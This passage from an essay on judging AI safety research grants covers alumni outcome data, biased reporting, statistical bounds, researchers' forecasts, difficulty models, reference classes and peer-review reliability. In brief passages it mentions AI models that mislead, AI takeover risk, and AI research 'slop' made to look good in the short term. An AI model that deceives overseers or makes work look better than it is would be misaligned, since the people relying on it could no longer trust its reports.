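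AI Safety Camp's organisers, citing a preliminary result from the same assessment, put the cost of each new researcher at about $12,000 to $30,000. The two ranges are consistent if the camp spends roughly $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. At that cost, the $60,000 in the running example could instead produce two to five new researchers. To compare that with a 20% chance that other researchers use a paper, the funder would have to decide how much a new researcher is worth. The assessment's headline figures don't cover what the new researchers go on to achieve.

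The best outcomes come from the mentoring programme MATS. utilistrutil's evaluation of 72 alumni from 2021 to 2023 found that 78% were working on alignment and 68% had published alignment research. The publication figure measures delivery. A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of that survey, warns that taking part was voluntary and that the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. It gives the same warning about alumni's opinions on how much MATS helped them.

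Missing survey replies can greatly distort a publication rate. Suppose a programme has 150 alumni, 72 of them answer a survey, and 49 of those (68%) have published. The true rate could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the others have published, to 85%, if all of them have. MATS also selects its participants and gives them mentors, so a high rate among its alumni doesn't show how they would do working alone on a grant.

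### Why so few results are public

Publishing a verdict on an individual can hurt them. Sempere assessed each grantee and shared the results with some of the fund's managers, several of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He did not publish them because a bad review could embarrass someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his verdicts were speculative. Several of Alexander's grantees also asked him not to discuss their progress. Reviewing a large organisation raises fewer of these problems, which is one reason to expect less public information about independent researchers.

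When Open Philanthropy made its first grants, it expected to publish detailed reviews of how each one performed. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* why Open Philanthropy had dropped this plan. If a grant had a 50% chance of working, its failure shouldn't necessarily change anyone's mind about how to give. Many grantees also did roughly what they had promised without achieving the larger goal, and few had clearly succeeded or failed. Staff would instead call grantees about every six months, and score their own earlier predictions when considering a renewal.

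Davis is right that a funder learns very little from one failed long shot, but it can learn a lot from a hundred long shots. If staff gave each of 100 independent grants a 10% chance of success and only two succeeded, they were almost certainly too optimistic. The funder can learn this only if it records the outcome of every grant, including the dull ones. Open Philanthropy planned to prioritize publishing what was especially informative, such as unusually clear or large lessons and impact. That helps readers who want lessons, but they can't calculate a success rate from it.

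This distortion can be large. Suppose 20 out of 100 projects succeed, meaning that other researchers use their results. If the public hears about 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, it hears about 16 of each. The success rate among the projects it hears about is then 50%, although the true rate is 20%.

Checking results only when a grantee asks for more money has a similar effect. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, who had little time for follow-up, expected to look back at grants mainly when the same people applied again. The manager has a good reason to review those grants carefully, because their results affect the new funding decision. But people whose projects failed may be more likely to leave the field and never apply again.

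A fuller record might not cost much. A fund that makes 50 grants of $60,000 spends $3 million. For another 2%, or $60,000, it could hire an evaluator for six months at the same rate as the researcher in the example. With a funding bar of $1.20 per dollar, the evaluation would have to produce $72,000 of value. It would do that if its findings raised the return on the fund's next $3 million by 2.4 cents per dollar.

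### What a run of failures can rule out

Even a perfect record would leave a lot of uncertainty about rare successes. If each project has an independent chance p of success, the chance that n projects all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true success rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This makes 3 ÷ n an approximate upper bound on the success rate, with 95% confidence. The approximation works well once n is above about 30.

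| Projects, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 73 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The results from Refine's five participants are therefore compatible with a programme that reaches its target almost half the time. A funder could spend $18 million on 300 projects at $60,000 each, see no decisive success, and still not rule out a success rate of 1%. To rule out the 0.3% chance of changing how AI systems are built in the running example, the funder would have to support about 1,000 projects without a success, at a cost of $60 million.

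A single success doesn't narrow the estimate much either. One success in 300 projects is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true success rate from about 0.008% to 1.8%.

The formula also assumes that the projects are independent. If ARC's 197 proposals were independent, they would put the chance of a $50,000 idea below about 1.5%, but many of the entrants had similar ideas. If the proposals amounted to only 15 separate attempts, the bound would be 18%. The formula also requires the funder to recognise success. If the funder notices only half of the successful projects, 300 apparent failures are compatible with a success rate of 2%. The formula is almost useless when success means reducing the risk of catastrophe, because such reductions are so hard to observe.

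After 300 failures, the odds of success might still be 1%, but zero fits that result better. An applicant who cites the bound as support for 1% is misusing it, and would need some other reason to believe that figure.

Whether a run of failures is reason to stop funding depends on how much a success is worth. If a success is worth $5 million, a $60,000 project needs a 1.44% chance of success to clear the bar, and 207 failures in a row would be enough to rule that chance out. If a success is worth $100 million, the project needs only a 0.072% chance, and the funder would have to pay for about 4,160 failures in a row, at a cost of $250 million, before the record alone could rule that out.

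## How to estimate the odds when there is no record

A funder can't pay for thousands of failures before deciding on the next application, and it has almost no past cases of an independent project changing how AI systems are built.

A funder can ask researchers for their odds, multiply the chances of each step needed for success, base an estimate on how much effort has already failed, or use a success rate from another field. These methods can give odds that differ by a factor of several hundred for the same $60,000 project, partly because they estimate different things.

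### Asking the researchers

The people working on an approach usually know the most about it. To get a useful forecast from them, a funder has to ask for a probability, a deadline and a description of success that someone else could check.

In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth, who worries about useless projects crowding the field, proposed to work out what agents are and how they form abstract concepts, and then to build an AI that learns human values. He estimated a better than 50% chance that this would work before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. He expected AGI in roughly 10 to 15 years.

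A year later, in an update to *The Plan* (2022), he explained where the figure came from. Based on his rate of progress, he privately expected the work to take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. He then allowed for bad surprises and for the tendency of plans to overrun. A funder that doesn't know about an adjustment like this might adjust the forecast for delays a second time.

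Nobody can score Wentworth's 50% forecast yet, but the deadlines for some of his smaller forecasts have passed. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022. He later reported that an attempt in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had basically not worked, but that one on an image-generating network had gone quite well. In 2022 he gave a 40% chance that the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one or two years.

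By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment researchers would soon settle on shared questions and methods, and his estimate of the odds of a good outcome had dropped below 50%. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives no new odds and describes an open-ended search for the next theoretical advance. One reader, who had stopped following the details in mid-2024, thought progress was slow given how close Wentworth seemed to think he was.

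Forecasts made at 40% should fail more often than they come true, so missing one isn't a sign of bad judgement. The updates are more useful to a funder than the original 50%, because they show that Wentworth had counted on other researchers joining him and that he stopped doing so within three years.

Wentworth's optimism also depended on his view that MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, had been asking not quite the right questions. MIRI had announced in 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. Wentworth may be right about the reason, but almost anyone with a new agenda can explain why the last one failed, so a funder should still count the failure when it sets odds for the successor.

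The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on a related problem for years. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem that ARC then used for its prize contest. ARC wants to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour, in enough detail to predict what the network will do in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to run ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

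Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He calls the work a gamble, but thinks that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would pay off and greatly reduce the risk. He also says that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A funder could check whether this has happened before paying for a second year.

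Some forecasts are too vague to check. In *Research Agenda*, a researcher who is looking for more funders recalls predicting at the end of 2023 that solid intermediate results would arrive by the end of 2025 and a robust solution to alignment by 2030. The researcher is "pretty satisfied" with how that is turning out, but an outsider can't judge this without knowing what would have counted as a solid result.

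The wording of an estimate also matters. In *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Buck (2023) looked back at a talk about his favourite plan for aligning powerful AI and regretted sounding too relaxed about its risks. He thought that if companies followed such a plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, there was a 10–20% chance of this leading to an AI takeover. Someone could describe the same estimate as an 80–90% chance of avoiding a takeover, which sounds much more like a recommendation.

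Researchers' forecasts for their own projects tend to be too high even when everyone is honest, because people choose approaches they believe in. Suppose 20 researchers consider an idea whose true chance of success is 5%. Their estimates average 5%, but only the two most optimistic, at 15% and 20%, decide to work on it. A funder who asks only those two will get an average estimate of 17.5%. Christiano, for instance, thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed than ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, and the people making those attempts presumably disagree. A funder should also ask researchers who turned an approach down, though their estimates will tend to be too low.

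For the $60,000 project, the funder could ask the applicant how likely the detector is to beat a linear probe on two new models by the end of month six. If the funder collects 40 such forecasts that average 60%, and 14 come true, it should treat the next applicant's 60% as more like 35%. It would still know little about the same applicants' forecasts that their work will change how companies build AI, because almost none of those will come true in time to check.

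### Multiplying the steps

A funder can estimate a project's overall odds by listing everything that has to happen, estimating the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplying those chances together. For the $60,000 project to change how AI systems are built, the list might look like this.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Models' internal activity really does reveal that they are about to mislead | 30% |
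| The researcher builds a detector that works in six months | 20% |
| An AI developer adopts it | 10% |
| Nobody else would have produced it anyway | 50% |

The product is 0.3%, the figure used so far for the chance that the project makes a difference. Without the last step, it would be 0.6%, the chance that the project leads to a detector that a developer adopts.

The field's history can help estimate the odds of individual steps even if there is no record of the whole sequence. *The Story So Far* describes how researchers used one AI to interpret another that had only 512 artificial neurons, and found combinations of neurons that stood for recognisable ideas, including God. The work attracted tens of millions of dollars, but by 2024 or 2025 researchers were confused again. A funder who knows this would be wary of giving the first step an 80% chance of success just because a detector had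 worked on a small model.

Small errors in the steps can compound into a large error in the product. If each of the four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. The chance of changing practice could then easily be as low as 0.075% or as high as 1.2%. With the values used earlier, the project would return $1.03 per dollar at the lower figure, which is below the funding bar of $1.20, and $2.90 at the higher one, which is above it. If all four estimates are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16.

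Each chance also has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, which is easy to forget. A funder might know that developers adopt about 10% of the detection methods that researchers publish. But most published methods don't work very well, and developers might adopt 40% of the ones that do. Using 40% raises the product to 1.2%. On the other hand, if a newcomer can build the detector in six months, other people probably could too. If that lowers the last step from 50% to 20%, the product falls to 0.48%. The correlation between steps is positive in the first case and negative in the second, so a funder can't correct for it by always adjusting up or always adjusting down.

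Dividing a project into more steps can also lower the estimate. Suppose someone divides a project into four steps and gives each a 70% chance, which makes the overall chance 24%. If someone else divides the same project into eight steps and also gives each one 70%, the overall chance is under 6%. Smaller steps should have higher chances, but people who are unsure tend to avoid numbers close to 100%.

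The list also covers only one route to success, and a project can have several. In *The Plan*, Wentworth described two: a way of measuring abstractions, and mathematical results about which structures evolve in trained systems. He added that his odds also included many variations on these and some completely different routes. In the $60,000 project, the detector might fail so clearly that a company drops a similar one it was about to rely on. A company might hire the researcher, who then improves its monitoring. Someone else might use the code to build a better method. If each of these has an independent 0.2% chance of changing practice, the total rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%.

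Multiplying the odds of each step can also check somebody's overall estimate. Christiano says ARC depends on two big bets. The first is that everything a computer does, including the behaviour of a huge neural network, has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results. The second is that finding the explanation of a behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds behaviours automatically, so he hopes a similar process could find explanations, but he gives this bet less than a 50% chance.

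If "very likely" means 90% and "less than 50%" means 40%, the chance that both bets succeed is 36%. An overall chance of 10% then implies about a 28% chance that everything else goes right, including finishing in time. A funder who thinks ARC has much less time than the 28% implies can lower the overall estimate without judging the mathematics.

### Starting from the effort already spent

Some problems don't break down into steps that anyone can estimate. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. In the model, a problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in money or some other resource. The problem is solved as soon as the total amount put in reaches D, and any smaller amount achieves nothing.

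Someone who has no idea how large D is might think it equally likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million, between $10 million and $100 million, and so on. This is a log-uniform distribution. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of solving the problem by the time spending reaches z is

P(D ≤ z) = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x).

Now suppose people have spent z without success. That rules out every difficulty up to z. To find the chance that an extra amount e will be enough, divide the probability that D lies between z and z + e by the probability that it is above z:

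P(success with e more) = ln((z + e) ÷ z) ÷ ln(y ÷ z).

The lowest plausible difficulty, x, has dropped out, so the funder doesn't need to know it. When e is small compared with z, the formula is approximately

e ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)).

Suppose researchers have spent $1 billion on alignment without solving it, and solving it could take a total of anything up to $1 trillion. Doubling the total to $2 billion has a 10% chance of solving the problem. The next $100 million has a 1.4% chance, and a $60,000 project has a chance of about 1 in 115,000. For that project to return an expected $1.20 per dollar, a solution would have to be worth about $8.3 billion.

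The model's estimate is about 350 times lower than the 0.3% from multiplying steps, but the two figures don't conflict. The 0.3% is the chance of changing how somebody builds AI systems, whereas the model estimates the chance that this project's money is what finally solves the whole problem.

Even 1 in 115,000 may overstate the grant's counterfactual impact. If the difficulty is just over $1 billion, the field will soon solve the problem anyway, and the grant only brings the solution forward slightly. Suppose the field will spend a total of $10 billion before it is too late. The grant turns failure into success only if the difficulty lies in the last $60,000 of that total, which has a chance of about 1 in 1.15 million.

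### How far to trust the formula

The formula needs only two inputs, and one of them matters much more than the other.

| Already spent | Highest plausible difficulty | Chance that $60,000 more solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 1 in 38,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 115,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 230,000 |
| $10 million | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,900 |

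Raising the highest plausible difficulty by a factor of 100,000, from $10 billion to $1 quadrillion, makes success only six times less likely. Lowering the figure for money already spent by a factor of 100 makes it about 60 times more likely. The funder therefore has to decide which problem's spending to count. Spending on alignment as a whole might total $1 billion, but spending on detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity might total only $10 million, and using that smaller figure makes the $60,000 project look far better.

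In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt extended the model from single problems to whole fields that contain many of them. A small project will usually target one of the smaller problems, where its money counts for more. But Cotton-Barratt warned that a single part of a problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case solving several of the other parts would help only a little.

The formula assumes that the problem can be solved. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project's copy of Cotton-Barratt's essay, asked him how long he expected people to practise before a *Harry Potter* spell started working. Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of working on a problem should be multiplied by the chance that it can be solved.

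The chance that alignment is solvable should fall as failures accumulate. Suppose that before anyone started, people thought there was an 80% chance that it was solvable, at a cost between $1 million and $1 trillion. Spending $1 billion without success rules out half of that range on a logarithmic scale. That leaves a 40% probability for the remaining solvable cases and 20% for the impossible ones, so the chance that alignment is solvable drops to 67%. The odds for the $60,000 project fall from 1 in 115,000 to about 1 in 173,000. This drop is much smaller than most people would expect after $1 billion of failure, because a solution could easily cost more than that.

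People usually have information that the formula leaves out. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem that includes a long, predictable task as well as the unknown part, so no early attempt can succeed. Proving that a detector works on the most advanced models might be like this, since any method would need many expensive tests. A problem can also have a slow but certain solution, which limits how difficult it can be. In both cases the probability concentrates around a known cost instead of spreading evenly.

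Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers another way of being unsure about difficulty. People who give an outcome a 10% chance might think extra work could change those odds. Or they might think there is a 90% chance that the outcome is almost impossible and a 10% chance that it will happen anyway, in which case extra work changes nothing. The paper, which is about the chance of a flourishing future, concludes that this possibility makes work on such a problem only modestly less valuable. For a funder, middling odds from an undecided expert are therefore a weaker reason to pay for research than the same odds from someone who has a definite idea of what the research would change.

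Cotton-Barratt also discusses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of success with a small extra amount e is α × e ÷ z. Here α describes how quickly higher difficulties become less likely, and he thought it would be harder to guess than a maximum difficulty. With α at 1, the $60,000 project has a chance of about 1 in 17,000. Both distributions make the chance proportional to the grant's share of everything spent so far. This is probably the model's most useful result, since an exact figure such as 1 in 115,000 depends on guesses that nobody can check.

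### Borrowing a success rate from another field

If alignment has no record, a funder can use a similar field that has one as a reference class. The funder can then find the share of cases in that field that succeeded and adjust for how alignment differs.

About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials eventually wins approval. Anneal puts the share of Y Combinator start-ups that reach a value of $1 billion at one in twenty. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2020 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

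The success rates of the three classes are 10%, 5% and 14%, all well above the 1.44% that a $60,000 project needs if success is worth $5 million. But a drug or a start-up may take ten years to succeed, and the mathematicians had twenty, while the grant lasts six months. The next table spreads each success rate evenly over six-month periods.

| Reference class | Overall success rate | Rate per six months | Return per dollar at the six-month rate |
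|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in clinical trials, over ten years | 10% | 0.5% | $0.44 |
| Y Combinator start-ups, over ten years | 5% | 0.3% | $0.21 |
| Clay problems, over twenty years | 14% | 0.4% | $0.32 |

With the rates divided this way, none of the classes supports the grant. The division is crude, because nobody approves a drug after its first six months, and early work can be essential to a success years later. But the decision depends more on whether a six-month grant is like a whole drug programme or a twentieth of one than on whether alignment is like medicine, business or mathematics. A funder that expects to renew the grant several times should compare the full cost of those renewals with the overall success rate.

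The classes also differ in ways that adjusting for time can't fix. Drugs enter trials only after years of laboratory work, so the 10% leaves out compounds that failed earlier. An untested detection method from a newcomer is more like a compound at that earlier stage. Y Combinator's companies were chosen over many other applicants and can raise far more money if they do well. The Clay problems became famous because so many people had failed to solve them, so they are harder than ordinary research questions, and the 14% is the combined chance for all the world's mathematicians.

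Alignment might be harder or easier than any of these. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew its possible difficulty as a scale from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible. A funder who picks a reference class is in effect picking a point on this scale without knowing how hard alignment is.

People can also pick the cases within a class that suit them, and when there are only two or three, that choice can matter more than anything in the cases themselves. Wentworth ran into this in 2022, when trying to predict the next big advance in AI. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had arrived about five years into the previous wave of excitement, and another five years had passed since. Going by that interval, the next advance was due, but earlier waves had taken 10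 to 15 years, so five looked unusually fast. He ended up giving a 20–30% chance to AGI within about five years, and his median was much later.

A funder can guard against this by writing down several classes before looking up their success rates, then checking whether they lead to different decisions. If the funder needs at least a 1.44% chance of success and every plausible class gives the $60,000 project less than 1%, the funder doesn't have to decide which class is best. If the classes lead to different decisions, the funder should find out why. In the example above, the cause was how long the work takes, which the funder can learn more about than the true difficulty of alignment.

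### When AI systems do the research

Past success rates come from research that people did mostly without AI. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and so far they seem to help much more with some kinds of work than with others. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. A month earlier, Kirgis and co-authors reported that AI agents had done all the engineering for two open-ended research projects, but the research's original authors rejected both results.

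Two rejected papers don't give a failure rate, and ten successes on chosen targets don't show how often AI would succeed on targets somebody else chose. But it makes sense that the results differ, because an AI system can keep trying until measurements show that a particular failure has become rarer, and there is no such measure of whether an open-ended study asked a good question or drew the right conclusion.

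The $60,000 project contains both kinds of work. AI can write the code and test the detector against simple baselines, perhaps in days instead of months. That should raise the 70% chance of delivery, so a funder that relies on old delivery rates will probably underestimate it. It is less clear that AI can determine whether a detector that catches today's models would catch a more capable model that was trying to hide.

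Christiano expects this kind of judgement to remain a problem. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and he is hiring someone to automate as much of their work as possible. But he warns that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop", work made to look good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI's solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. Wentworth also plans to hand some work to AI if time is short, and expects the main limit to be whether people understand enough to tell real progress from slop.

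Automation also helps the applicant's competitors. In the step-by-step estimate, suppose AI doubles the chance that the researcher gets the detector working in time, from 20% to 40%. The chance that the project leads to a detector that a developer adopts then rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. But if AI also makes the detector easier for others to build, the chance that nobody else would have built it might fall from 50% to 20%. The chance that the grant makes the difference would then fall from 0.3% to 0.24%.

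Cotton-Barratt's model gives a similar result. Suppose AI makes each dollar buy ten times as much research. If only the $60,000 project benefited, its chance of solving alignment would rise from 1 in 115,000 to about 1 in 11,500. But the rest of the field benefits too, so suppose its total effort grows from the equivalent of $1 billion to $10 billion at the old prices. That growth has a 33% chance of solving the problem. If it doesn't, the next $60,000 grant has about a 1 in 77,000 chance. This is only slightly better than before, because the field's total effort has grown tenfold along with the amount of research the grant buys.

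A funder should therefore be careful with a proposal whose main advantage is that AI will speed it up. Speed is worth most when the researcher has something that others with the same AI tools lack, such as an unusual question or a good way of checking the answers. Working faster also helps less if there is less time to work. Christiano's 10% is the chance that ARC succeeds before AI makes its researchers obsolete, so better AI can both help ARC work faster and bring its deadline closer.

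## Whether funders can tell similar projects apart, and what to do if they cannot

Even after estimating carefully, a funder may have ten proposals that look about equally likely to fail. Their odds may really be about the same, or the proposals may differ in ways the funder can't see.

In the earlier example, ten projects cost $60,000 each, and each is worth $5 million if it succeeds. If every project has a 1.2% chance of success, each returns an expected $1.00 per dollar, below the funding bar of $1.20. Rereading the proposals can't help, because the projects all have the same odds. If instead two projects have a 6% chance and the other eight have none, the average is still 1.2%, so a project chosen at random still returns an expected $1.00 per dollar. But the two good ones return an expected $5.00 per dollar, and a funder who could identify them should support both.

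The funder's judgement doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the funder sorts the ten projects into a stronger five and a weaker five, and each good project has a 70% chance of landing in the stronger group. The stronger five then have an average chance of 1.68% and return $1.40 per dollar, which is above the bar. If a good project's chance of landing in that group is only 60%, the group returns exactly $1.20 per dollar. At 50%, the sorting is no better than a coin toss, and the return stays at $1.00.

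### How far experts agree about value

Sempere, who had checked the results of 23 early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, also tested how consistently people judge research. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, a study for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, he asked six researchers to compare 15 pieces of writing, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed them two pieces at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

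The researchers ranked the pieces fairly similarly but disagreed enormously about how much they differed in value. One judged the best piece to be about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion. They also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers to three linked comparisons implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the figure at 33 when he compared the two directly.

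A funder can't determine from an agreed ranking of outcomes whether a small chance of the best one is worth more than a good chance of a modest one.

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried again with nine large grants, including $429,770 for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI and $1,145,000 for AI safety research at UC Berkeley. Six researchers, at least four of whom had taken part in the earlier exercise, each spent two or three hours estimating how much difference every grant had made relative to the others.

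Participants began with two methods. One was the app, which now accepted ranges as well as single numbers. The other was a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. Sempere showed them their answers from both methods and asked for a best guess. After an hour's discussion, they guessed again.

When the same person valued the same grant using both methods, the two 90% ranges often didn't overlap. After the discussion, the group mostly agreed. Many participants attributed most of the value to a single grant and thought several others were close to worthless, though they disagreed about how much harm a grant could have done.

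Sempere considers this agreement only a weak sign of accuracy, because people can converge through social pressure as well as by sharing what they know. Estimates can also overlap just because their ranges are wide. One participant's final range for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which is compatible with almost any other answer.

A funder comparing ten new interpretability proposals would have a harder job than the participants did. The 2018 grants paid for very different kinds of work, and by 2022 the participants knew something about how that work had turned out.

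Comparing different kinds of work is also difficult. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value various things relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. Among the 50 usable responses, the median value of such a researcher was equal to that of giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker.

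In the median answers, one technical AI academic was worth five typical technical researchers, and 13 such academics were worth as much as a five-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy. One reader found the policy comparison extremely implausible because the US government has so much power over AI companies. Another thought the answer would vary greatly depending on how the five percentage points were defined. The blogger recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

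The survey is also relevant to what funders could achieve by spending the money elsewhere. The blogger valued a researcher at a rounded $100,000, and a reader pointed out that adding one person to a MATS cohort cost only about a quarter or a fifth of that. If both figures are right, training returns four or five dollars of value per dollar spent, far more than the $1.20 that the $60,000 project has to beat. However, someone replied that the last person admitted is worse than the typical graduate, and that others have already paid for much of that person's preparation.

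Another commenter thought that even among people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher, the best might have more than 10,000 times the impact of the least impressive. If that is even roughly right, applicants who look alike on paper are very unlikely to have equal impact.

### How well grantmakers forecast their own grants

A funder can find out how well its staff predict the results of grants by recording their predictions and checking them later. Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants by March 2022, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that staff had scored as true or false.

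The predictions were fairly well calibrated: events happened about as often as staff expected. The main exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, but there were just eight of them. A reader of Open Philanthropy's forum version of the review argued that small errors in the same direction at several confidence levels pointed to general overconfidence. A regression posted in reply gave this some support, with a slope between 0.77 and 0.996, where 1 would be perfect calibration.

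Calibration alone doesn't help a funder choose. If half of all projects succeed, someone who gives every project a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any of them apart. The Brier score also takes account of that ability. It is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

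When about half of the predictions come true, as they did here, the score is roughly

0.25 + calibration error − resolution.

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Prieto puts it at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting predictions into two equal groups, one in which 69% come true and one in which 31% do.

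That is close to the 70% accuracy that made the ten hypothetical projects worth sorting. But Open Philanthropy's predictions covered events that differed widely in difficulty, from hiring an analyst to changing a law, so staff may have been telling easy milestones from hard ones more than good projects from bad ones. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, and had scored only 743 of the 1,345 that were due.

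Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. More effort might improve them, but Prieto wasn't sure it would be worth the time. Staff made about one prediction for every $1 million granted, so a funder of $60,000 projects would have to forecast much more often to learn anything about its own judgement.

Later evidence from another funder is similar. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts that had resolved, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Staff were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and slightly too pessimistic about those they thought unlikely. They and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, seems to have published no newer figure for its own grantmakers' accuracy. It closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026.

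### What peer review can predict

Scientific funders have much larger records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score applications, and researchers have compared those scores with what the grants produced.

In its review of the research, the blog Nintil begins its case for peer review with a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that reviewers scored better tended to produce more publications, citations and patents. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%.

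Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds applications that score worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one random grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would rank them correctly about 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

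These findings can be reconciled because a few grants receive very many citations and many receive hardly any, so a score can explain very little of the variation and still predict a worthwhile difference in the average. Fang and colleagues estimated that a score ten percentile points better was associated with about 96 more citations, in a sample where half of the grants had fewer than 128. They warn that some of this relationship may be spurious, since newer grants tended to have better scores and papers had come to receive more citations. Li and Agha avoided that problem by comparing grants from the same year and field.

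For a hits-based funder, the link between scores and the most-cited papers matters more than the 1%, but the advantage may still be too small. Fang and colleagues calculate that if the NIH funded only the better-scored half of these grants, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. A grantmaker who sorted the ten hypothetical projects equally well would raise the return from $1.00 to $1.16, just short of the bar. Citations measure use by other researchers, so these results don't show that reviewers can tell which projects will change how companies build AI.

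### When reviewers disagree

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues asked 43 scientists to review 25 applications in a replica of the NIH process. The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of the study, adds that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

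Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, cautioned against taking the lack of agreement at face value, because the applications were all of high quality. Reviewers' reliability is the share of the variation in their scores that comes from real differences between applications:

reliability = (spread of true quality)² ÷ ((spread of true quality)² + (spread of errors)²).

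If true quality and reviewer error both have a spread of 1 point, the reliability is 50%. If the funder then looks only at the best applications, whose true quality varies by 0.3 points, reliability drops to 8%, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. So when reviewers disagree about similar proposals, the funder can't tell from the disagreement whether the proposals are nearly equal or the reviewers are missing real differences.

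Reviewers at other funders agree more. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65, still below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. It attributes only 3.1% of the disagreement to stable tendencies of individual reviewers, so correcting for those tendencies probably wouldn't help much.

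Studies differ on how closely reviewers agree, even within one European Union programme for researchers, the Marie Curie Actions. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes very high agreement. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review*, which used data from later years, found that all three reviewers' scores were within 10 points of one another for 25% of 50,727 proposals, while for 12% no two reviewers' scores were that close.

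Averaging more reviews can make scores more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, given the low reliability typical of a single reviewer. That many reviewers would be hard to justify for a $60,000 grant. Language models could supply extra reviews cheaply, but reviews from one model would tend to share the same mistakes.

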